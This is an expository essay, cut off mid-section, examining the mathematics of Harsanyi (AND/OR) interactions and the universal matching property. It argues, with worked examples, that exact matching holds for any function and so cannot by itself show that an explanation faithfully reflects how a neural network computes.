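# What the universal matching property of Harsanyi interactions guarantees about a neural network

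## Masked inputs, AND and OR interactions, and the faithfulness claim

Harsanyi interactions are numbers that divide a neural network's output among groups of input parts. For a sentence, there is one number for each word, each pair of words, each triple and so on, and they add up to the network's score for the sentence. A team led by Quanshi Zhang at Shanghai Jiao Tong University uses them to explain the outputs of trained networks. According to the team's central theorem, the universal matching property, the same numbers also reproduce the network's output on every copy of the sentence with some words blanked out. The team says this guarantees that the explanation is faithful to the network. The strength of that guarantee depends on what "faithful" means, and the team has worded the claim differently over the years.

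### One sentence, masked word by word

*Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs* (Ren, Li et al., 2023) begins with the example sentence "sit down and take it easy" as input to a deep neural network (DNN), a network with many layers. Each of the six words is an input variable, a part of the input that the method treats as a single unit. Masking a word means replacing it with a baseline value that represents its absence. In a language model, this value can be a fixed embedding, a set list of numbers used in place of the word's own. Since each word is either present or masked, the sentence has 2^6 = 64 masked versions, including the one with every word present. An input with n variables has 2^n.

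The same method works for other kinds of input. *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns* (Zhang, Ren and Lou, 2026) treats image patches as variables. For three-dimensional objects made of scattered points, it masks a part by moving that part's points to the centre of the object.

A network usually outputs many numbers, so the analyst must choose one to explain. For a classifier, this is often the log odds of the correct category, log(p/(1−p)), where p is the probability the network gives that category. If N is the set of all n variables and S is any subset of N, then v(S) is the chosen output when the variables in S are present and the rest are masked. Thus v(N) is the output on the real input, and v(∅) is the output with everything masked.

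The words "take", "it" and "easy" together mean roughly "calm down", which none of them means alone. In an illustration from Ren and Li's team, this phrase adds 2.0 to the network's output. To see how such a number is calculated, suppose the whole input were those three words and the network gave the outputs in the middle column below. These outputs are invented, and chosen so that the phrase again adds 2.0.

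| Words present | Output v | Interaction I of exactly these words |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| take | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| it | 0 | 0 |
| easy | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| take, it | 0.1 | 0 |
| take, easy | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| it, easy | 0.5 | 0 |
| take, it, easy | 2.4 | 2.0 |

The right-hand column fills up from the top. "Take" and "easy" separately account for 0.6, but the version with both of them scores only 0.4, so the pair gets −0.2. The full phrase scores 2.4, the smaller sets account for 0.4 of that, and the triple gets the remaining 2.0. In general, the Harsanyi interaction of a set S is

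I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v(T), summed over all subsets T of S,

where |S| is the number of variables in S. Outputs enter with a plus sign when T is smaller than S by an even number of variables and with a minus sign when the difference is odd.

The group also calls I(S) an AND interaction because it counts towards the output only when every variable in S is present. If "it" is masked and "take" and "easy" are kept, the interaction between all three words no longer counts. The remaining values add up to 0.1 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.4, which is the network's output in the table. An interaction's order is the number of variables in it, so "take it easy" is an interaction of order three.

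### Why there are OR interactions as well

Some effects take several AND interactions to express. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Qihan Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a picture of a dog with two spotty regions, either of which is enough to trigger a "speckles" pattern. (The Ren of the 2023 paper is Jie Ren.) Suppose the pattern adds an amount c when one region is visible, and no more when both are. AND interactions need three numbers to express this: c for each region, and −c for the pair to undo the double counting. With k interchangeable regions, they need 2^k − 1.

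An OR interaction does the same job with one number. It counts towards the output when at least one variable in its set is present. To use both kinds together, Qihan Ren and colleagues split every output into two parts, v(S) = v_and(S) + v_or(S). They apply the formula above to the AND part, and to the OR part they apply its mirror image:

I_or(S) = −Σ (−1)^(|S|−|T|) v_or(N∖T), summed over all subsets T of S,

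where N∖T is everything except T. Swap the meanings of "present" and "masked" and an OR interaction turns into an AND interaction with its sign reversed. Nothing in the network dictates the split between the two parts. The team's procedure searches for the one that makes the sum of the absolute values of all the interactions as small as possible.

The result is what the group calls a logical model, a stand-in for the network on the masked versions of one input. Its output when the variables in S are present is

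h(S) = v(∅) + Σ I_and(T) over the non-empty sets T inside S + Σ I_or(T) over the sets T that share at least one variable with S.

The universal matching property states that h(S) = v(S) for each of the 2^n possible sets S. The proof is short and algebraic. The full list of interactions is as long as the list of outputs it reproduces, or about twice as long when both AND and OR interactions are used, so it is too long to read unless the input is very small. The group therefore adds a second, largely empirical claim, that the interactions are sparse: only a few are salient (larger in absolute value than a chosen threshold), and the rest are close to zero.

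### From bargaining to neural networks

The quantity comes from cooperative game theory, where players form coalitions and v(S) is what the coalition S can earn. Zhang's group cites Harsanyi (1963), *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*, but Dehez (2017), in *On Harsanyi dividends and asymmetric values*, dates the idea to a 1959 paper and traces it to a decomposition that Lloyd Shapley had already used in a proof. Harsanyi called the quantity a dividend. Besner explains that every coalition guarantees a payment to be divided among its members, in addition to what they receive from their other coalitions.

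If each coalition splits its dividend equally among its players, each player's total is its Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint gain and a popular way of scoring a neural network's inputs. In the example above, "it" gets a Shapley value of 0.67, a third of the triple's 2.0. "Take" also gets 0.67, although the dividends show that "take" has some effect alone and "it" has none.

In combinatorics, the same formula is called the Möbius transform. *Dressed coherent states in finite quantum systems* (2017) credits it to Gian-Carlo Rota as a generalisation of the inclusion–exclusion rule, which counts the members of overlapping sets by adding the sets' sizes and correcting for the overlaps. *Polyhedral Methods for Cooperative Games* (2026) treats the two names as synonyms and gives the inverse formula, in which v(S) is the sum of the dividends of all subsets of S. For AND interactions,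 this inverse formula is the matching property. The same work describes the dividends as coordinates that express a game as a weighted sum of "unanimity games". Each unanimity game is an AND rule, because it assigns 1 to any coalition that contains a given set of players and 0 to all others.

The group applied this existing mathematics to neural networks, treating input variables as players and the network's output as the coalition's earnings. Jie Ren and colleagues arranged the interactions as a causal graph, a diagram in which each pattern switches on when all its words are present and then adds its effect to the output. They specified that "causal" refers to the relation between the network's input and its output, not to causes in the world that the data describe. Later work by Mingjie Li and Zhang in 2023 and by Lu Chen and colleagues in 2024 introduced OR interactions. By then, by its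 own count, the group had produced more than 30 papers in three years.

### What the group has claimed, from 2023 to 2026

The earliest wording of the faithfulness claim, by Jie Ren and colleagues, is also the boldest. They wrote that because the causal graph matches the network on all 2^n masked versions of the input, it is guaranteed that the graph "encodes the same logic (i.e. the same set of interactive concepts)" as the network. They called the graph a faithful explanation of the network's "inference logic" and, later, the unique faithful explanation.

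In the bracketed gloss, an "interactive concept" is a set of variables together with its interaction, which is calculated from the masked outputs. Two systems that agree on all those outputs therefore have the same interactive concepts by definition. If "the same logic" means only this, the guarantee holds. The theorem does not establish the stronger reading, that the network reaches its answer by checking for "take it easy" as a unit.

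One of their tests measures unfaithfulness as the average squared gap between the network's outputs on masked inputs and the sums of the effects. For a small network trained on television news data, the interactions score about 10^−11 and Shapley values score 125.5. But the formula makes the gap zero for any network, so the interactions' score can only be rounding error. Another test is more informative, because it could have failed. The team trained networks to imitate formulas with known AND and OR patterns, and the strongest interactions overlapped with those patterns almost completely (0.97 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match). However, the team only compared the interactions with the formulas and did not look for the patterns inside the networks.

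In 2024, Qihan Ren and colleagues made a more elaborate argument. They reviewed earlier attempts to explain a network by fitting a simpler surrogate model to its outputs, and objected that good matching of outputs "cannot fully guarantee that the two models use exactly the same inference patterns". The objection is to those earlier explanations, though out of context it could be mistaken for an admission about their own method. They then present interactions as the solution, and two pages later list four properties that in their view do guarantee faithfulness: matching, sparsity, transferability (salient interactions found in one input tend to turn up in others) and discrimination (the same interaction consistently favours the same category).

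Still, the objection is general, and it seems to apply to what the group itself calls a "surrogate logical model". The objection is not about how closely the outputs agree, so it is not answered by showing that this model matches the network exactly where earlier surrogates were only close. If matching is not enough by itself, the faithfulness claim also depends on the other three properties. The group has proved sparsity under three conditions on the network's behaviour, while the support for transferability and discrimination comes from observation.

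By August 2026 the wording is milder. Zhang and colleagues require only that the logical model match the network within a tolerance of 2% of the average difference between the output on the whole input and the output with everything masked. In their discussion, they acknowledge that AND and OR interactions are just one possible representation, and that the explanation is "not fully equivalent to the true function the ANN models" (ANN stands for artificial neural network). They describe the method as a projection that expresses whatever patterns the network really has in terms of interactions.

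This concession is limited. The same paper treats interactions as "primitive inference patterns" of the network, locates them in the network as a whole rather than in particular neurons, and suggests that they may be more fundamental than the neurons and circuits that other researchers study. It seems fairest to judge the programme by this latest version, which still uses the word "faithful".

### Two senses of "faithful"

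Much of the current usage of "faithful" goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which separated two properties that researchers kept mixing up. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects the model's true reasoning process. Jacovi and Goldberg also found that the tests of faithfulness in use relied on unstated assumptions. One of these, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process, bears directly on the matching property.

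It is easy to accept the half of that assumption which says that an explanation is flawed if it predicts different outputs from the model's. The 2023 wording also depends on the other half, that the same outputs imply the same reasoning, if "logic" is to mean more than a list of interactions. Jacovi and Goldberg set out the assumption for others to debate, without endorsing it. They also proposed to stop treating faithfulness as all-or-nothing and to ask how faithful an explanation is, and on which part of the input space.

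Later papers give the two halves separate names. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) uses "behavioural faithfulness" to mean that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. It contrasts this with explanatory faithfulness, a term taken from Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi, which requires the steps of the explanation to match the model's own mechanisms. Under the paper's definition, the explanation has to predict the model's intermediate activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer) over a stated distribution of inputs. This is more commonly called mechanistic faithfulness, and *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes the contrast between mechanistic and behavioural faithfulness as standard. That paper studies driving software that writes out its reasons.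 Such reasons can be behaviourally faithful without being mechanistically faithful, because they may fit the scene and the manoeuvre perfectly while the software computes the manoeuvre without using them.

Here, behavioural faithfulness means that an explanation agrees with the model's outputs on a stated set of inputs, and mechanistic faithfulness means that it agrees with the computation that produces the model's outputs.

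The words "on a stated set of inputs" are needed because behavioural faithfulness, too, can be defined in more than one way. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, showed that any two of three accepted measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. The measures differ in which altered inputs they compare with the original, what they count as a good result on each, and how they combine the results. The paper deals with scores for single features and with selected passages, not with interactions, but the matching property involves the same three choices. Its altered inputs are the masked versions of one input under one baseline, a good result is a small gap between h(S) and v(S), and all 2^n gaps must be small. Each choice is defensible, but a different one could favour a different explanation.

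The theorem covers only the network's behaviour on 2^n masked versions of a single input. Does the agreement extend to other inputs, such as another sentence, or the same sentence with "easy" changed to "slowly"? How exact is it after the analyst drops the small interactions to leave a readable list? And can we infer from it, alone or together with sparsity and transfer, how the network computes its answer?

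## The proof of exact matching and the functions it covers

The proof of the matching property uses no facts about neural networks. It starts from a list of 2^n outputs and works the same way whatever produced them. The guarantee therefore covers a wide class of functions, so we learn little about any one of them from knowing that it holds.

### Why every output but one cancels

Take AND interactions first. The claim is that, for every set S of input variables, the interactions of all the sets inside S add up to the output on S:

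Σ I(T) = v(S), summed over all subsets T of S.

The empty set counts as a subset here, with I(∅) = v(∅). Jie Ren and colleagues prove the claim by substituting the definition of I(T) into the left-hand side. Each I(T) is itself a signed sum of outputs v(L) over the subsets L of T, so the left-hand side becomes a double sum:

Σ over T ⊆ S of [ Σ over L ⊆ T of (−1)^(|T|−|L|) v(L) ].

The same output v(L) turns up many times in it, once for every set T that contains L and lies inside S. Collecting those terms gives each output a single coefficient:

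Σ over L ⊆ S of v(L) × [ Σ of (−1)^(|T|−|L|) over all T with L ⊆ T ⊆ S ].

Everything now depends on the square bracket. Suppose S has d more variables than L. Any set T between them consists of L plus some number m of those d variables. There are C(d, m) ways to choose m variables out of d, and each choice contributes +1 if m is even and −1 if m is odd. By the binomial theorem, the bracket equals

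C(d, 0) − C(d, 1) + C(d, 2) − … = (1 − 1)^d,

which is 0 whenever d is at least 1. If d is 0, then L is S itself, the only possible T is S, and the bracket equals 1. So v(S) survives and every other output disappears.

Pairing the sets also shows that the sum is zero, without the binomial theorem. Any variable that S has and L lacks splits the sets between L and S into pairs that differ only in that variable. The sets in each pair differ in size by one, so they have opposite signs and cancel. For example, if S is the words "not", "good" and "film", and L is "not" alone, the sets in between are "not" (+1), "not good" (−1), "not film" (−1) and all three words (+1), and their signs add up to zero.

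### The OR theorem from the same proof

For OR interactions, the claim is that

v_or(S) = v_or(∅) + Σ I_or(T), summed over all sets T that share at least one variable with S.

*Defining and Extracting Generalizable Interaction Primitives from DNNs* (Chen, Lou and colleagues, 2024) proves this directly by sorting the terms into four cases. The proof is shorter if we swap "present" and "masked", as Qihan Ren and colleagues do to turn OR interactions into AND interactions, and then apply the AND theorem.

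Let w(T) = v_or(N∖T), which labels the same outputs by the variables the analyst masks instead of those that remain. Let J(T) be the AND interaction calculated from w. Comparing the formulas for the AND and OR interactions gives I_or(T) = −J(T).

The OR theorem follows from applying the AND theorem to w twice. Applied to the set N∖S, the AND theorem shows that v_or(S) is the sum of J(T) over all sets T that lie wholly outside S. Applied to the full set N, it shows that v_or(∅) is the sum of J(T) over all sets T. The difference v_or(S) − v_or(∅) is therefore minus the sum of J(T) over the sets with at least one variable in S. Since −J(T) is I_or(T), this difference is the sum of I_or(T) over those sets, as the OR theorem states.

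If an analyst uses both AND and OR interactions, each kind matches its own part of the output, so their sum matches the total output, however the analyst has divided the outputs between the two parts. The only requirement is that the total include the output with everything masked exactly once. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) assigns that output to the AND part and sets the OR part to zero there.

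### A table with a pattern and a table without one

Suppose a network scores the words "not good film" for sentiment, with positive numbers for praise and negative numbers for complaint. The outputs in this example are invented.

| Words present | Output v | AND interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 |
| not | −1 | −1 |
| good | 3 | 3 |
| film | 0 | 0 |
| not, good | −2 | −4 |
| not, film | −1 | 0 |
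| good, film | 3 | 0 |
| not, good, film | −2 | 0 |

Only three interactions are nonzero. "Good" adds 3, "not" subtracts 1, and the two together subtract another 4, which changes the sentiment from positive to negative. With "film" masked, the interactions inside "not good" add up to −1 + 3 − 4 = −2, which matches the network's output. With "not" masked, only the 3 for "good" remains, which matches the output for "good film".

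The next table contains eight numbers with no pattern behind them.

| Variables present | Output v | AND interaction I |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | −2 | −7 |
| 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | −5 |
| 1, 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 1, 3 | 3 | 10 |
| 2, 3 | −6 | −8 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 |

With variables 2 and 3 present, the interactions add up to 5 + 2 − 5 − 8 = −6. With 1 and 3 present, the sum is 5 − 7 − 5 + 10 = 3. All eight interactions add up to 1. The match is as exact as in the film example, even though there is no reasoning here for the interactions to be faithful to. The largest interaction, a "pattern" worth 10 between variables 1 and 3, is just the amount needed to bring 5 − 7 − 5 up to the required 3.

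The exact match is guaranteed because the formula turns 2^n outputs into 2^n interactions, and the sum turns them back into the same outputs. Similarly, a polynomial with ten adjustable coefficients can pass through any ten points with different horizontal positions, so an exact fit is no evidence that the points came from a polynomial.

The theorem therefore holds for a trained network, for the same network before training, and for a random generator that returns a fixed number for each masked version of the input. Chen and colleagues state the AND part of the theorem for "a well-trained DNN", but their proof does not depend on training. Qihan Ren and colleagues, from the same group, calculated interactions for several image, text and point-cloud networks from random initial parameters to the end of training. At the start, most of the interaction strength lay in the middle orders, presumably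 in part because the ten image patches they used as variables form 252 sets of five but only ten sets of one. In the first phase of training, the middle- and high-order interactions weakened and the low-order ones strengthened. In the second phase, interactions of increasingly high order appeared.

The match is exact before, during and after training. The sizes of the interactions change as a network learns, and may well reflect something about what it has learned.

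The interactions add up exactly to the masked outputs even when those outputs contain measurement errors, but the individual interactions can be much noisier than the outputs. Chen and colleagues calculate that if every masked output has independent random noise with variance σ², an AND interaction among k variables has noise with variance 2^k σ², because it combines 2^k outputs. For ten variables, the variance is 1,024 times as large as that of a single output, and the typical error is 32 times as large.

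*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (Bordt and von Luxburg, 2022) shows how noise produces false interactions in practice. It uses a checkerboard function, whose only true interaction is between a chosen number of features. Bordt and von Luxburg estimated the function's output for each set of kept features by averaging over random samples, using between 100 and a million. With too few samples, false interactions appeared among smaller groups of features. For a checkerboard in three features, these disappeared with enough samples. For one in seven features, the true interaction was easy to detect, but measuring it precisely required a prohibitive number of samples. Checking whether the interactions reproduced the estimated outputs would not have exposed the false ones.

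### What uniqueness means

Jie Ren and colleagues also prove that the Harsanyi interaction is the only quantity that satisfies the matching requirement, hence the phrase "unique faithful explanation". This is correct once the AND form is fixed. The requirement gives 2^n equations, one for each masked version of the input, in 2^n unknown interactions. The equation for the fully masked input determines I(∅). Each equation with one variable unmasked then has one unknown left, as does each equation with two variables unmasked after that, and so on up to the full set, so every interaction is uniquely determined.

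However, the equations assume that an interaction counts only when all its variables are present. A different rule gives different equations, with their own unique solution. Li and Zhang (2023), in *Defining and Quantifying AND-OR Interactions for Faithful and Concise Explanation of DNNs*, claim uniqueness separately for the AND formula and the OR formula. They call a set of interactions faithful if the triggered effects add up to the network's output whichever variables the analyst masks. By this definition, the film example has at least two faithful explanations, the AND list and an OR list. The OR list also has three non-zero numbers: −5 for "not", −1 for "good", and 4 for the pair, which now counts when at least one of the two words is present. "Good" alone scores −1 + 4 = 3, "not" alone scores −5 + 4 = −1, and both together score −5 − 1 + 4 = −2.

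The two lists are equally exact and short, but "good" has an effect of 3 in one and −1 in the other. Both numbers are correct, because the AND list measures the change "good" makes when every other word is masked, and the OR list measures the change it makes when every other word is present. The matching property alone gives no reason to regard either number as the network's own.

Qihan Ren and colleagues write that a non-zero AND interaction shows that the network as a whole "must equivalently encode an AND relationship", even though no single neuron does so. In the same sense, the network in the film example equivalently encodes an OR relationship between "not" and "good", with a value of 4.

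A majority vote is an even clearer example. Let the output be 1 if at least two of three variables are present and −1 otherwise. The AND interactions are −1 for the empty set, 0 for each single variable, 2 for each pair and −4 for all three. The OR interactions of the non-empty sets have the same values. Starting from −1, we can add each non-empty set's value either when all its variables are present or when at least one is, and both rules give the right output for every input. A machine that produces this output may use neither rule and instead count the variables present.

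Chen and colleagues themselves give an example of this ambiguity. Their formula in five variables can be matched exactly by either four interactions, some AND and some OR, or six AND interactions. They describe the problem as unavoidable in real networks, where no one knows the true formula.

### The seven axioms

The group has a further argument for the AND form. Jie Ren and colleagues prove that Harsanyi interactions satisfy seven axioms, most of which describe sensible behaviour for any way of sharing out credit:

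- *Efficiency*: all the interactions add up to the output on the whole input. This is the matching property for S = N.
- *Linearity*: if the outputs of two models are added together, so are their interactions.
- *Dummy*: a variable that contributes the same amount whatever else is present has no interactions with other variables.
- *Symmetry*: two variables that affect the output in the same way in every context have the same interactions with the rest.
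- *Anonymity*: renaming the variables changes nothing.
- *Recursion*: the interaction of a set with one more variable is the set's interaction when that variable is present, minus its interaction when the variable is masked.
- *Interaction distribution*: if the output rises by c exactly when all the variables in a certain set are present, that set has an interaction of c and all others have zero.

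In the film example, "film" never changes the output, so it is a dummy and all its interactions are zero. The example also illustrates recursion. Adding "not" changes the output by −5 when "good" is present and by −1 when "good" is masked, and the difference of −4 is the interaction between "not" and "good".

Li and Zhang say that the axioms make the measure more trustworthy. The axioms are a reasonable defence of the formula, because it would be odd to use a measure that changed when someone renumbered the words. But they are properties of the arithmetic, so they hold for the table of arbitrary numbers just as they do for a trained network. The interaction distribution axiom also assumes much of what is in dispute, because it requires the formula to return a single number for a function that is an AND rule. For an OR rule, such as the one for the dog's speckles, the OR formula returns a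 single number.

Jie Ren and colleagues also prove that the Shapley interaction index and the Shapley Taylor interaction index, which extend the Shapley value to groups of variables, are weighted sums of Harsanyi interactions, as the Shapley value itself is. They take this to mean that the interactions explain the elementary mechanism of the other scores. The result is useful for seeing how the scores differ, since each divides up the large interactions differently. But any list from which one can recover every v(S) is enough to calculate anything defined in terms of v, and the AND list is only one of many.

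### Other exact expansions

The best-known alternative is the Fourier expansion from the analysis of Boolean functions, which are functions of on/off variables. A variable has the value +1 when it is present and −1 when it is masked. The expansion gives each set of variables a coefficient and multiplies it by the product of the variables' values. For a single word, the coefficient is added when the word is present and subtracted when it is masked. For a pair, it is added when both words are in the same state and subtracted when they are in different states.

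O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, prove that every function that assigns a real number to each combination of n on/off variables has exactly one such expansion. They show that an expansion exists by building the function out of 2^n pieces, each of which is non-zero for a single combination. The expansion is unique because the 2^n products can express every function in a space of 2^n dimensions. They therefore form a basis, which means that each function can be written as a weighted sum of them in only one way. The same argument applies to any 2^n functions that can express all the others. The AND rules are such a set, and Kang, Erginbas and colleagues (2024), who also use the Harsanyi formula to explain networks, call it the "AND basis" in their slides for *Learning to Understand*.

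Here are three exact expansions of the film example. In all of them, the constant term and every coefficient that involves "film" are zero.

| Form | "not" | "good" | "not" and "good" | When the pair's number counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | −1 | 3 | −4 | when both words are present |
| OR | −5 | −1 | 4 | when at least one word is present |
| Fourier | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1 | positively when both are in the same state, negatively otherwise |

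In the Fourier form, "good" alone scores 1.5 + 0.5 + 1 = 3, which is again correct.

The AND form starts from the fully masked input and describes what the words add to it. The Fourier form starts from the average output over all masked versions, which is 0 here, and the squares of its remaining coefficients add up to the variance of the outputs, 3.5. This makes it convenient for studying how much an output varies, and *Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (2026) presents it as background for a study of transformers, the architecture behind most language models. *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) points out that the standard Fourier form gives every combination of present and absent variables the same weight, and examines how to adapt it when some combinations are more likely than others.

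A lookup table is also an exact form, though nobody would call it an explanation. It has one rule for each masked version, such as "if exactly these words are present, output this number". O'Donnell and Tan's building blocks amount to the same thing. For the film example, the table needs six non-zero numbers, twice as many as the AND form.

The length of a list depends on the form as well as on the function, which complicates the natural objection that the lookup table is not sparse enough. An AND rule among three variables needs one number in the AND form and eight in the Fourier form, each equal to 1/8. A parity rule, which gives 1 if an even number of three variables are masked and −1 otherwise, needs eight numbers in the AND form but only one in the Fourier form. A short AND list is therefore evidence that the AND form suits the outputs well. It is weaker evidence that the network works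 by AND rules, and it becomes stronger only if an analyst has tried other forms and found that they do worse.

The n-Shapley values of Bordt and von Luxburg extend Shapley values from single features to groups. They give a score to every group of at most n features, where n is a limit the analyst chooses, not the number of variables as it is elsewhere. They are ordinary Shapley values when the limit is one and Harsanyi interactions when there is no limit. The scores always add up to the output on the whole input, but when the limit is smaller than the number of features, different functions can have the same scores. In the film example, the Shapley values are −3 for "not", 1 for "good" and 0 for "film". A simpler network that always added −3 for "not" and 1 for "good" would have the same Shapley values, but its output for "good" alone would be 1 instead of 3.

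The full list has an advantage over Shapley values because it preserves all the information in the masked outputs, but its drawback is its length. Von Luxburg described this dilemma for the whole family of methods in a 2023 workshop talk, which the statistics blogger Jessica reported on. The scores are guaranteed to represent a function faithfully once the limit on interaction size is as high as the largest interaction in the function, but by then there may be far too many interactions for anyone to interpret.

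Bordt and von Luxburg also prove a result that further narrows the meaning of uniqueness. For any way of writing a model as a sum of pieces, each of which depends on its own group of features, some rule for assigning outputs to incomplete inputs makes the Harsanyi formula return exactly those pieces. One such rule sets v(S) to the sum of the pieces whose features all lie inside S. The interactions are therefore unique only after the analyst has chosen a rule, and an analyst who preferred a different breakdown could obtain it by choosing a different rule.

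Bordt and von Luxburg computed interactions for a nearest-neighbour classifier, which keeps its training examples and classifies a new case by looking up the most similar ones. On small data sets such as German credit records, they found that the classifier's expansion contained very high-order interactions, although the classifier was often less accurate than a model with no interactions at all. They note that one can explain its decisions by describing this procedure and showing the neighbours. The interactions describe the classifier's outputs correctly, but someone who had only the interactions would not easily guess that it works by looking up examples. The experiment averages over real data instead of using fixed baseline values, but this does not affect the conclusion.

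### The group's reply

Zhang's group relies on more than exact matching. Chen and colleagues call it a significant advantage but "not the ultimate guarantee" of faithfulness, which is close to the objection based on the arbitrary table. They also look for interactions that recur in different networks trained for the same task. An interaction found in only one network may be a product of overfitting, in which a network learns accidents of its training data, so they don't treat it as a faithful concept even if it belongs to a sparse list that matches every output. On this view, the theory's empirical claims are that interactions are sparse and transfer between networks, and the theorem guarantees that the interactions together match every output.

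This is a good reply, but it is harder to follow because Chen and colleagues use the name "universal matching" for two theorems. The first is that *all* the interactions together reproduce the outputs exactly. The second is that a *few* salient interactions reproduce them approximately, if the network's response to masking meets certain conditions. One condition is that the average output rises as more variables are present. The arbitrary table fails this condition because its average falls from 5 with no variables present to about 1.7 with one and 0 with two, then rises to 1 with all three. The approximate theorem therefore does not apply to every function, which is why we can learn something from it about the functions it does apply to.

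Kang and colleagues present the transform as a change of basis. Separately, they model explainable functions as having only a few large coefficients, most of which involve few variables.

If such a model fits a real network, that is a substantial discovery. An input with ten variables has 1,024 masked versions, and very few tables of 1,024 numbers can be closely approximated by a sum of twenty AND interactions. A network whose outputs can be approximated this way would have a regularity that random numbers almost never have.

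## From the full list of interactions to a short one

The matching theorem applies to the full list of interactions. With ten input variables, there are 1,024 AND interactions, counting the one for the empty set. Leaving out any nonzero interaction makes the sum differ from the network's output on at least one masked version of the input. A list short enough to read is therefore an approximation, and its accuracy depends on the network.

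### What the dropped interactions add up to

A common rule in the group's papers counts an interaction as salient if its absolute value exceeds 5% of the largest one. Suppose about 50 of the 1,024 interactions pass and the analyst drops the other 970 or so. The output on the unmasked input includes every AND interaction in its sum, so the errors from dropping them can add up. If all 970 were just below the threshold and had the same sign, dropping them would shift the output by about 48 times the largest interaction (970 × 0.05). The theorem does not rule this out, because any 1,024 numbers are the interactions of some table of outputs. Even with random signs, the typical shift would be about 1.6 times the largest interaction.

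In real networks, the dropped interactions seem to add up to much less. Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, ranked the interactions of networks for images, tables and point clouds by strength, and found that the strengths fall roughly exponentially below the threshold. If each dropped interaction were 10% weaker than the one before, they would add up to at most half the largest effect.

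In an appendix, Ren and colleagues argue that most of the dropped interactions are exactly zero, because only an unrealistically elaborate network could make so many outputs add and subtract to a tiny nonzero remainder. This seems inconsistent with their own curves, because a quantity that falls exponentially gets small without reaching zero. The only way to know the error is to compare the short list's sums with the network's outputs. Zhang and colleagues did this with the 100 strongest interactions and found a close fit overall.

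Setting the threshold as a share of the largest effect also makes a short list ambiguous. One dominant interaction can push nearly all the others below the 5% threshold, so a short list may mean that the network responds to few patterns, or only that it responds to one much more strongly than to the others.

### The search for a good split

The group tries to shorten the list before cutting it, by dividing each output between AND and OR interactions. Li and Zhang write the two parts as

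v_and(S) = ½v(S) + p(S) and v_or(S) = ½v(S) − p(S).

The number p(S) cancels when the parts are added, so the analyst can choose it freely for each masked version. This gives 2^n free parameters, or 1,024 for ten variables. The procedure usually starts with every p(S) at 0 and then adjusts them to minimize the sum of the absolute effects.

This sum is a Lasso penalty, a standard tool in statistics for finding short formulas. Reducing an effect from 0.1 to zero lowers the total as much as reducing another from 5.1 to 5, so the minimum usually has many effects at exactly zero. (Squaring the effects instead would reward shrinking the large ones and leave many small ones in place.)

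Even with so much freedom, the search cannot find a short list for every table of outputs. A list with fewer than 1,024 adjustable numbers has probability zero of exactly matching 1,024 arbitrary outputs, whichever AND and OR rules it uses. This limit does not determine which short list the search returns when one exists.

### Several lists with the same total

Take two variables x1 and x2, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when masked, and let the output be their sum.

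| Variables present | x1 + x2 | x1 AND x2 | x1 OR x2 | AND plus OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| one | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The second and last columns agree in every row, so

x1 + x2 = (x1 AND x2) + (x1 OR x2).

The left side has two independent effects, while the right side has two interactions between the variables. Both descriptions have two terms, and in both the absolute effects total 2. No other list can have a lower total, because every term counts when both variables are present, so the effects must add up to 2. The search therefore has infinitely many equally good answers, since any weighted average of the two descriptions also totals 2. The even mixture has four terms of 0.5 each, so the minimum total does not guarantee the shortest list.

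The same thing happens in the earlier film example, where "not" scored −1, "good" scored 3 and the two together scored −2. All the lists below reproduce these outputs without using the word "film".

| "not" | "good" | Both present | At least one present | Total of absolute effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 3 | −4 | 0 | 8 |
| −4 | 0 | −1 | 3 | 8 |
| −3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 8 |

If d is the effect in the fourth column, the other three effects must be −1 − d, 3 − d and d − 4 to match the outputs. The total is then 8 for every d from 0 to 3 and larger for any other d. Adding interactions that involve "film" cannot lower the total, because masking "film" in the longer list leaves a list for the other two words whose total is no larger.

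The top row has a strong negative pattern, "not good", worth −4. In the middle row, "not" is worth −4 by itself and the phrase only −1. A reader would draw different conclusions from these two rows about whether the network treats "not good" as a unit, and the procedure has no basis for preferring either row. The starting point p(S) = 0 gives the bottom row, once we combine the AND and OR entries for each single word (with one variable, the two rules are the same). This row already has the minimum total, so a search could stop there with four terms, even though three are enough.

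Such ties arise whenever two variables each raise the output and the pair's own interactions are not negative. An analyst can then move the same amount out of each single effect and into each of the pair's AND and OR interactions without changing any output or the total. A program with a fixed starting point and search method will presumably return the same list each time, but the program's settings, rather than the network's outputs, determine which of the tied lists it returns.

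### How much a small tolerance can change

Li and Zhang acknowledge a trade-off between faithfulness and conciseness, and suggest shortening the list further by letting each output change slightly. They allow a change of up to 5% of |v(N) − v(∅)|, the difference between the outputs on the whole input and on the fully masked one. Ren and colleagues allow 4%. In the August 2026 version, Zhang and colleagues set the tolerance, ε, at 2% of the mean difference over all inputs.

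That tolerance is the same for every input because it comes from a mean. If the mean difference is 5 units of log odds, ε is 0.1. This is 2% of the difference on a typical input, but 20% on an input where masking everything changes the output by 0.5.

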